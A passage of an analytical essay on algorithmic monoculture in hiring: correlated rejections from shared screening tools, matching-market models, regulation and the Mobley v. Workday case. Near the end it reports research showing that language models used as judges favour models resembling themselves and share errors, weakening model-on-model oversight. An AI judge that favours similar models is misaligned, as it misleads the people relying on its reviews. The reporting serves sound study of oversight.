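| One uses the algorithm, the other its own | 6.47 and 6.31 | 12.78 |
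| Both use the algorithm | 6.33 and 6.33 | 12.65 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does (6.47 against 6.35, or 6.33 against 6.31), but the total is the lowest in the table when both use it. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. With separate rankings, the second firm could still notice a candidate the first one missed.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who comes first, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second on that list. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can slow down every driver. The loss in the example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm is much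 better than the firms' own judgement. At an accuracy of 60%, the total would be 13, more than the firms could achieve on their own.

### Many firms and the size of rare errors

The loss can be much greater with many firms. In Peng and Garg's model, an applicant's score is their true value plus a random error. Firms that share a tool get the same error, while firms with separate tools each get their own. An applicant gets a job if at least one score clears the common cutoff, so with separate tools only the highest score matters.

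Suppose Alice is a better applicant than Bob, but a single score puts Bob ahead a quarter of the time. If every firm uses the same tool, Bob will still come out ahead a quarter of the time, however many firms there are. If each firm scores them separately, Alice and Bob will each get a lucky score somewhere. With enough firms, the largest errors in their favor will be about equal, so Alice's highest score will be above Bob's. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, firms with separate tools end up hiring almost exactly the best applicants, even if each tool is very noisy.

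The proof requires very large errors to be rare enough that the error distribution has a tail lighter than the exponential. Normally distributed errors meet this condition, as do errors with a fixed upper limit. Peng and Garg (2024) examined the opposite case, where very large errors are common, in a second paper, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*. In that case, one large overestimate is enough to get anybody hired. With enough firms, everyone has the same chance of a place regardless of merit, and separate tools do no better than a lottery. When they simulated exponential errors, which fall between the two cases, adding firms made little difference. Nobody seems to have established which kind of error real hiring tools make.

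Applicants who find work in the 2023 model get jobs they like better when firms share a tool, as in the simulation by Kim and colleagues. With a shared tool, they all get their first choice, because anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it everywhere. Similarly, in school admissions, a single lottery number for all schools places more pupils in their first choice than a separate lottery at each school. A strong applicant may therefore have to choose between a better chance of the ideal job under monoculture and a better chance of some job under polyculture.

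In the model, someone whose shared score is too low gains nothing by applying to more firms. Peng and Garg count this partly as an advantage, because when firms use separate tools, people who can send many applications crowd out equally good people who can't.

### How much accuracy firms can lose

Peng and Garg compare markets where every firm has to share a tool with markets where none do. Real firms can choose, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the harm when they do. In its model, firms pick from any mixture of shared and private rankings. Once no firm could gain by switching, the total value of the people hired is at least half the highest total that any choice of the available tools would give.

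The proof compares this stable state with the best arrangement. Some of the people whom firms would hire in the best arrangement may already have jobs with earlier firms in the stable state. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the stable state achieves at least half of that total. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and firms could get it by switching to the tools they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already get at least that much.

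Hedden and Raghavan take the bound as reassurance that firms' freedom to choose keeps the loss modest. The bound allows a loss of half the value, which would not be modest, but that is the worst case, and in the example above the loss from the best arrangement is about 1%. A bigger concern is that the bound holds only if a tool is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Critics worry most about shared errors such as consistently marking down a foreign diploma, and a tool that does this fails the condition, since it will usually rank a better candidate with the diploma below a worse one without it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as such failures grow, and that no bound holds if the failures can be arbitrarily large.

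Hedden and Raghavan's other answer is to combine the separate tools into one. They simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and gave the tools errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single tool that averaged every firm's estimate produced the best hires. Separate tools did slightly worse, and one ordinary shared tool did worse still. Averaging did best because every decision used all the firms' information instead of just one firm's.

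Averaging works well if the tools make unrelated errors. The average of ten estimates then has a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with 0.5 for a single estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of 0.37, and adding more tools cannot bring it below 0.35. The experiments on rival language models suggest that real tools' errors are substantially correlated. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate tools lose much of their advantage for the same reason. They also doubt that anyone would build the combined tool, since that would require collecting every firm's data or asking every hiring manager for an opinion.

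The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a single tool may stop learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate's profile, a platform may treat that as a sign of low quality and stop showing it. They model this with a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines and learns about a machine only by playing it. Players who always choose the machine with the best record so far may abandon the best one after an unlucky start, and if they all share the same record, they abandon it together. They prove that over a long enough period, groups with separate records are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better of two machines.

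Hiring differs from slot machines because two firms can't hire the same person, so some have to try candidates lower on the list. Hedden and Raghavan therefore simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, with firms that learned from each other's results. One ordinary shared tool still led to worse hires than separate tools did, and it was worse at identifying the best candidates at the end. A tool that pooled the firms' initial information led to better hires than the separate tools did and was about as good at identifying the best candidates. Li and colleagues' *Hiring as Exploration* had tested a related remedy on interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. An algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates whose quality was more uncertain selected a more diverse group than algorithms that only ranked people by estimated quality.

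### Randomised selection and algorithmic pluralism

Creel and Hellman propose to break the pattern of repeated rejections without trying to find each mistake. Their method relies on multiplicity, which means that developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for individuals. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) review the research on multiplicity. They observe that developers who pick a popular model out of habit tend to end up with similar systems, and that deliberate, controlled randomness is one way to counter this.

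Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and ten of them are well qualified. One model finds nine of the ten but misses Juan. Another also finds nine but misses Alice. Both classify 999 of the 1,000 people correctly, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If ten employers all adopt the first model, all ten reject Juan. If each employer picks one of the two models at random for each applicant, Juan and Alice each have a one in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten. Either way, the employers pass about 90 qualified applications in total.

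Choosing at random among models creates no jobs, so it doesn't answer Hedden and Raghavan's main point. It would shorten the runs of rejections that keep someone out of work for years because of one model's mistake, and employers lose nothing by it when the models are equally good. But it doesn't help with a mistake that all the models share.

Jain and colleagues set a broader goal they call algorithmic pluralism. They borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision that people must get through to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. Jain and colleagues think severe bottlenecks need loosening even when the criteria are legitimate, so a licence requirement based on good evidence could still concern them if it closed off too many opportunities.

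Jain and colleagues distinguish variety in the tools from variety in the people who get opportunities, and argue that only the second is essential. They imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life each year, with a different 1% missing out each time. Everyone depends on the same algorithm, but nobody is shut out for long. Conversely, ten vendors with ten different models provide no pluralism if all ten turn away the same people. They suggest that employers use criteria that reflect their own priorities, such as hiring locally, and be somewhat willing to try people for whom the software's prediction is uncertain. They would also like applicants to be able to explain special circumstances, such as a gap spent caring for a relative.

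### What callbacks can and cannot measure

An audit of callbacks can test whether employers that share a tool screen out the same people, which is the first premise of the exclusion argument. It provides no evidence about the number of jobs, because fictitious applicants never take one and the researchers don't see whom the employer hires instead. If two-column résumés lost callbacks at every firm with the tool, that would show that people with such résumés are unjustifiably disadvantaged, and probably that people without them are equally advantaged, but total unemployment might not change.

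If researchers knew when employers adopted a shared tool, they could study its effect on jobs directly. They would need to know how long vacancies stayed open before and after, how many were withdrawn unfilled, and whether the same people stayed out of work for longer. Peng and Garg's model also predicts a difference in offers. In the example of ten employers with jobs for a quarter of the applicants, firms using the same tool make ten offers for every hire, because every successful applicant gets ten offers and accepts one, while firms with independent tools make about 1.1. The gap would be smaller in a real market, where firms make offers in turn, but employers' records of declined offers might show it.

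## Oversight that assumes employers err independently

Whether shared screening tools put more people out of work or only different people, somebody has to notice the wrongful rejections before anyone can correct them. At present that task falls mostly to each employer, and to officials who examine employers one at a time. The arrangement is reasonable if the following argument holds:

1. Every employer sometimes rejects people who could do the job.
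2. Employers' mistakes are unrelated to one another.
3. People whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to others.
4. Employers compete for good staff, so one of them will hire whoever the rest overlook.
5. Checking each employer separately is therefore enough to keep wrongful exclusion rare.

Employers' mistakes were only ever roughly independent, because recruiters with the same prejudices will misjudge the same people. Shared tools probably make them less independent. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% failed at all four, compared with about 3% if the decisions had been independent. Some of these applicants were surely unsuitable, but the experiments with known right answers show that rival products also often make mistakes about the same cases.

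### How many opinions twenty rejections contain

The formula for correlated samples, which earlier gave 3.1 independent decisions for ten applications, applies equally to employers or models acting as judges. Suppose n judges each score the same applicant, and each score has variance σ². If the judges are independent, the average of their scores has variance σ²/n. If any two scores have correlation r, the variance of the average is larger:

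σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging m independent scores would give a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty judges with a correlation of 0.25 therefore count as 20 / 5.75, or about 3.5, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 4 here.

| Judges | r = 0.10 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 |
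|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The rough estimates for the pymetrics models ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, so however many such models were used, they would be equivalent to at most about four to ten independent ones.

The formula bears on the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each member of a group is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, if 21 judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict will be right 97% of the time.

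Correlation limits how often the majority can be right. If all the judges copy one verdict for a random quarter of applicants and decide independently about the rest, their correlation is 0.25 and the majority is right at most 92.5% of the time. If applicants instead vary in how easy they are to judge, following a beta distribution with the same correlation, the ceiling is about 79%, because most judges will misjudge roughly one applicant in five. The effective number alone does not determine which ceiling applies.

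People reason much as Condorcet did when they take a string of rejections as proof that someone is unsuitable, although employers don't vote on applicants and one offer is enough. Suppose half of all applicants are suitable, and each employer rejects 50% of suitable applicants and 90% of unsuitable ones. After ten independent rejections, the chance that a person is suitable is 0.3%. If one tool made all ten decisions, the ten rejections carry no more information than one, and the chance is still 36%. A recruiter who is wary of someone's long job search may be counting the same mistake ten times, and so may the applicant. Bommasani and colleagues warn that repeated rejections can lead people to stop looking for work.

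### Trying elsewhere

Applying to more employers helps, but far less than it would if employers erred independently. If ten employers each reject 75% of applicants independently of one another, 5.6% of people who apply to all ten are rejected every time. With an intraclass correlation of 0.25 under the beta-binomial model, an applicant would need about 97 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time to 5.6%. Applying to employers that use different tools would work better, but applicants rarely know which tools employers use.

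The argument's last safeguard is competition for overlooked talent. When an employer passes over good workers, its rivals profit by hiring them. This works only if a rival can see what the first employer missed, which it can't do with the same tool, and gains enough to make looking worthwhile.

An employer may gain little from correcting a model's wrongful rejections. The average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, of which the models recommended about 1,400. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 12 good applicants because it misreads a foreign diploma. An employer that fixed the mistake would enlarge its pool of recommended applicants by less than 1%, and it would probably hire someone just as good even if it didn't. But every employer that uses the tool might reject those 12 people for the same reason. Competition corrects such mistakes better where suitable applicants are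 scarce, because an employer that can't fill a vacancy has a reason to look again at the people it rejected.

Employers also don't learn of these mistakes from experience, because they never see how the people they rejected would have performed. Hedden and Raghavan describe a market in which employers work down a ranking until they fill every job. This protects overlooked candidates only if real employers go that far down the list.

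### Rules that look at one employer at a time

US discrimination law tests for adverse impact one job at a time. The test is based on the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms one group far more than another. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that its effect on future employment policy was unclear. The order can't repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the statute behind the four-fifths rule, and private plaintiffs can still sue. In practice, it shifts more of the enforcement work to applicants, who have less access to employers' records than agencies do.

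Full enforcement would still miss most correlated rejection, because employers can all satisfy the four-fifths rule while rejecting the same people, who may share no legally protected trait. If every employer's software rejects an applicant for using a two-column résumé, the applicant has no discrimination claim unless that layout is more common in a protected group.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires yearly bias audits. The city's rules let a vendor give an auditor historical data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all these data before comparing groups, which can hide adverse impact in particular jobs. They want auditors to report results for each position.

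For correlated rejection, though, an auditor needs pooled data. The vendor's file may contain the same person's results at several employers, which no single employer has, but the auditor uses it only to compare group rates. If the file included an applicant code, the auditor could also report how many people with two or more applications failed every time, alongside the number expected if the employers' decisions were independent. This would require one extra table a year. The vendor's clients could then see how far their decisions overlap, though not whether the rejections were mistakes.

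The law also has more basic practical weaknesses. Employers have discretion over whether they fall within its scope, which limits its effect, according to research cited by Bommasani and colleagues. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The same article reports that a Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026. The Connecticut law makes each employer answer for its own tool but doesn't let it see other employers' decisions.

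The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, the date that Bommasani and colleagues give, but the EU has since postponed them. The Council of the EU's statement on adopting the amending law, *Artificial Intelligence*, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* both give the new date for stand-alone systems as December 2, 2027. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). As of late 2026, therefore, vendors of hiring software in Europe do not yet have to meet these rules.

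When they do apply, the duties will fall separately on providers, which develop the systems, and on deployers, such as employers, which use them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the people its decisions affect. The wording that activeMind.legal reproduces leaves each deployer free to organise its own resources for human oversight. If an applicant tries one employer in January and another in September, the first may have deleted its log before anyone compares it with the second's.

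Providers have a wider view than individual employers. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, and deployers must pass on relevant information. *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that this monitoring should cover interaction with other AI systems "where relevant." Two tools that reject the same person without exchanging any data don't obviously interact, so a provider could comply without ever counting repeated rejections. A regulator could still argue that Article 72 covers such a count because it measures performance.

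### What one employer's reviewer can see

Vendors and legislators mention human review at each employer more often than any other safeguard. A reviewer who reads the application can correct an individual decision, but spotting a pattern is harder. In the earlier example of the position with 2,404 applicants, the model rejected about 1,000, including 12 because of a foreign diploma. If a conscientious recruiter rereads 50 of the rejections, chosen at random, there is a 54% chance that none of the 12 is among them and a 34% chance that exactly one is. Even a recruiter who finds one will probably treat it as a one-off.

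If 50 employers using the same tool each reread 50 rejections and pooled their notes, they would have about 30 such cases, enough for anyone to see the problem. Pooling doesn't change the total amount of reading, but only someone who sees all the notes can connect the cases.

Reviewers may not be independent of the tool either. A recruiter who sees a low score before opening a résumé may look for reasons to agree with it. Bommasani and colleagues cite conflicting research on how people use algorithmic recommendations. Some studies found that following the recommendations led employers to better or less conventional applicants. Another found that people who judged with an algorithm's help discriminated more than those who judged alone.

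### Asking a second model

An employer that can't afford more recruiters might have a second language model recheck the people whom the first one rejected. The idea is sound if the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models err together. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

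both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the value if errors were independent, and the second is the excess from shared error. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly downloadable models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. They took each model's verdicts from its written answers and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

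Switching model families barely changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. With that type of probe the rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula explains why. In the table, the first model wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants, and a second model rechecks those rejections. The error rates are invented, and the correlations are those Gorbett and colleagues measured on claims, not applicants.

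| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | Suitable applicants whom both reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

A more accurate checker from the same family does better here than a checker from another family that errs as often as the first model. Any of these checkers would still help, because without a second look the employer would lose 10% of suitable applicants. But an employer that assumed independent errors would expect to lose 1% and would actually lose three or four times as many.

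Larger panels are subject to the limit that the effective-number formula above predicts. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, together provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44.

They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y," and count how often both models accept both. At least one of the two claims must be false, so the count gives a minimum for the shared error. A vendor could run a similar check by asking whether candidate A is better than B and then whether B is better than A. But the check misses consistent mistakes. Two models that always undervalue the same foreign diploma will never contradict themselves, and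 this is the kind of error that would hurt an applicant at one employer after another.

Models that check other models also tend to favour those that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models mark the free-text answers of other models to 8,707 hard questions, without the correct answers in front of them. They measured how similar two models were with a score that adjusts for chance:

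similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they matched on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, the score would be 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

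Models more similar to the judge got higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models tend both to resemble a capable judge and to deserve better marks. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model, from Meta, as right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

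Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Jo and colleagues' objection applies to this trend, because they showed that much of this kind of similarity disappears once the baseline allows for some questions being harder than others. Whether question difficulty explains the similarity matters less for oversight, because when both models fail on a hard question, the second still provides no check on the first.

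### *Mobley v. Workday*

One lawsuit has put before a court the question of whether to examine employers separately or together. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its AI-based screening discriminates by race, age and disability. He says he has applied to more than 100 positions at companies using Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. Four others over forty say they sent hundreds of applications through the system and failed almost every time. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics assessments. Workday has said that the connector in question only links to other companies' AI features.

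A run of 100 rejections is not conclusive evidence of discrimination. If each application independently had a 97% chance of rejection, 4.8% of people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time (0.97¹⁰⁰). A long run could also reflect shared criteria or applications for unsuitable jobs. A discrimination claim needs a comparison between groups, and the dispute has been over whether the plaintiffs can make one comparison covering all employers.

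On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed as a collective and let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join. Workday had argued that employers use its features differently and that applicants vary in their qualifications. Lin held that the recommendation system was a "unified policy" and that its effect on older applicants was a question common to all of them. She excluded people whom an employer screened out purely by its own criteria, because in those cases Workday's software would be no different from a spreadsheet. This exclusion resembles the distinction between a shared criterion and a shared model error.

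The case has since grown. In July 2025, Lin refused to exclude people who applied through HiredScore, a screening business that Workday bought in 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims*, 2025). On June 22, 2026, she allowed nationwide claims under California's employment law to go ahead because the plaintiffs allege that Workday took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters (Miller, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, 2026).

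The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had earlier backed Mobley's theory that a vendor can itself be liable. In a brief described in Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), it argued that a vendor is an employment agency if its software rejects or advances candidates before employers see them. This theory matters well beyond Workday because, if only employers can be liable, each can defend its own small share of the rejections and nobody has to answer for the total.

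On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny, which read both filings, Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court could judge Workday's role only job by job. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. In 2025, Lin had expected that graduation years and similar details would often be available in place of ages.

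Workday's most interesting argument is that the plaintiffs describe in their declarations the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If the software caused the rejections, one would expect better results where it was off.

This is the right kind of comparison, but it is weak evidence as it stands. When nearly every application fails, even a harmful tool changes the rejection rate only slightly. Suppose 3% of applications succeed at employers without the feature and 2% at employers with it, so the tool cuts applicants' chances by a third. A study would need about 3,800 applications to each kind of employer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The employers that switched the feature on may also differ in other ways. Equal rejection rates would not rule out correlated rejection either,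 since the 112 could reject the same people while the 500 reject different people.

The two lists would help anyone designing an audit because they identify a sharing group and a comparison group, which outsiders have otherwise had to guess. Only about 18% of the employers had a challenged feature on, so an auditor who assumed they all did would be wrong about most of them.

Lin has not ruled on either motion and will hear both on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, and each case would again cover one applicant and one set of jobs. Because the claims concern discrimination against protected groups, even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not establish that repeated rejection by one tool is unlawful in itself.

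### One tool to repair

The best defense of shared tools is that someone can inspect and repair them once for everyone. Suppose fifty employers use one tool with a serious flaw, and each has an independent 5% chance of discovering it in a given year. The chance that at least one discovers it is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If that employer tells the vendor and the vendor fixes the model, applicants to all fifty benefit. If each employer instead used a different flawed tool, each flaw would have only a 5% chance of discovery. Hedden and Raghavan similarly say that discrimination is easier to detect in a shared tool.

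The advantage depends on someone discovering the fault and telling the vendor. An employer working alone can easily miss it, as the example of the reviewer who rereads 50 rejections shows. From late 2027, EU rules will at least require deployers to pass on relevant information. Repair may also be harder where each client has its own model, as most pymetrics clients did, or writes its own criteria.

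A vendor could search its own records instead of waiting for complaints, but it may not have the right to. Workday told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that its contracts bar it from accessing applicants' data. The court noted an exception for court orders, and that Workday can identify an applicant's score if the customer consents. Contracts that protect applicants' privacy this way also prevent the one company that hosts all the decisions from checking them together. Vendors could add an exception for bias and error testing, but their customers would have to agree.

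Bommasani and colleagues propose auditing each position. They also want labour agencies to watch for people who are shut out of work and to track how widespread algorithmic monoculture is, and they want legislators to consider giving researchers access to hiring algorithms by law. Auditing each position would expose more adverse impact, but it would not address rejections that fall on the same individuals across groups.

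Tracking monoculture is harder than counting market shares, because agencies would need to know which components rival products share. Bommasani and colleagues give two more reasons to find out. An outage at a large vendor could delay hiring at thousands of employers, including federal agencies. And since employers are prohibited from agreeing among themselves on wages, regulators might ask whether competitors that pool data to train one vendor's screening tools also weaken competition for workers.

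Giving researchers access to hiring records would do the most to test the claim that employers err independently. Such a rule could follow the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Vendors will object that the records are confidential and commercially sensitive. But a first check, comparing the rate of systemic rejection with the baseline, needs only a table with a code for each applicant, a code for each position and the result. It doesn't need names, résumés or the model itself. Finding out whether the rejected people were suitable would take more, such as employers agreeing to let a random few of them through.

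One vendor's table would still cover only part of a job search. Someone who applies to five employers through Workday and five through another vendor would appear as two different people in two files, each with a short run of rejections. To join the files, the vendors would have to encode applicants' e-mail addresses by the same method, and a third party would have to hold both files.
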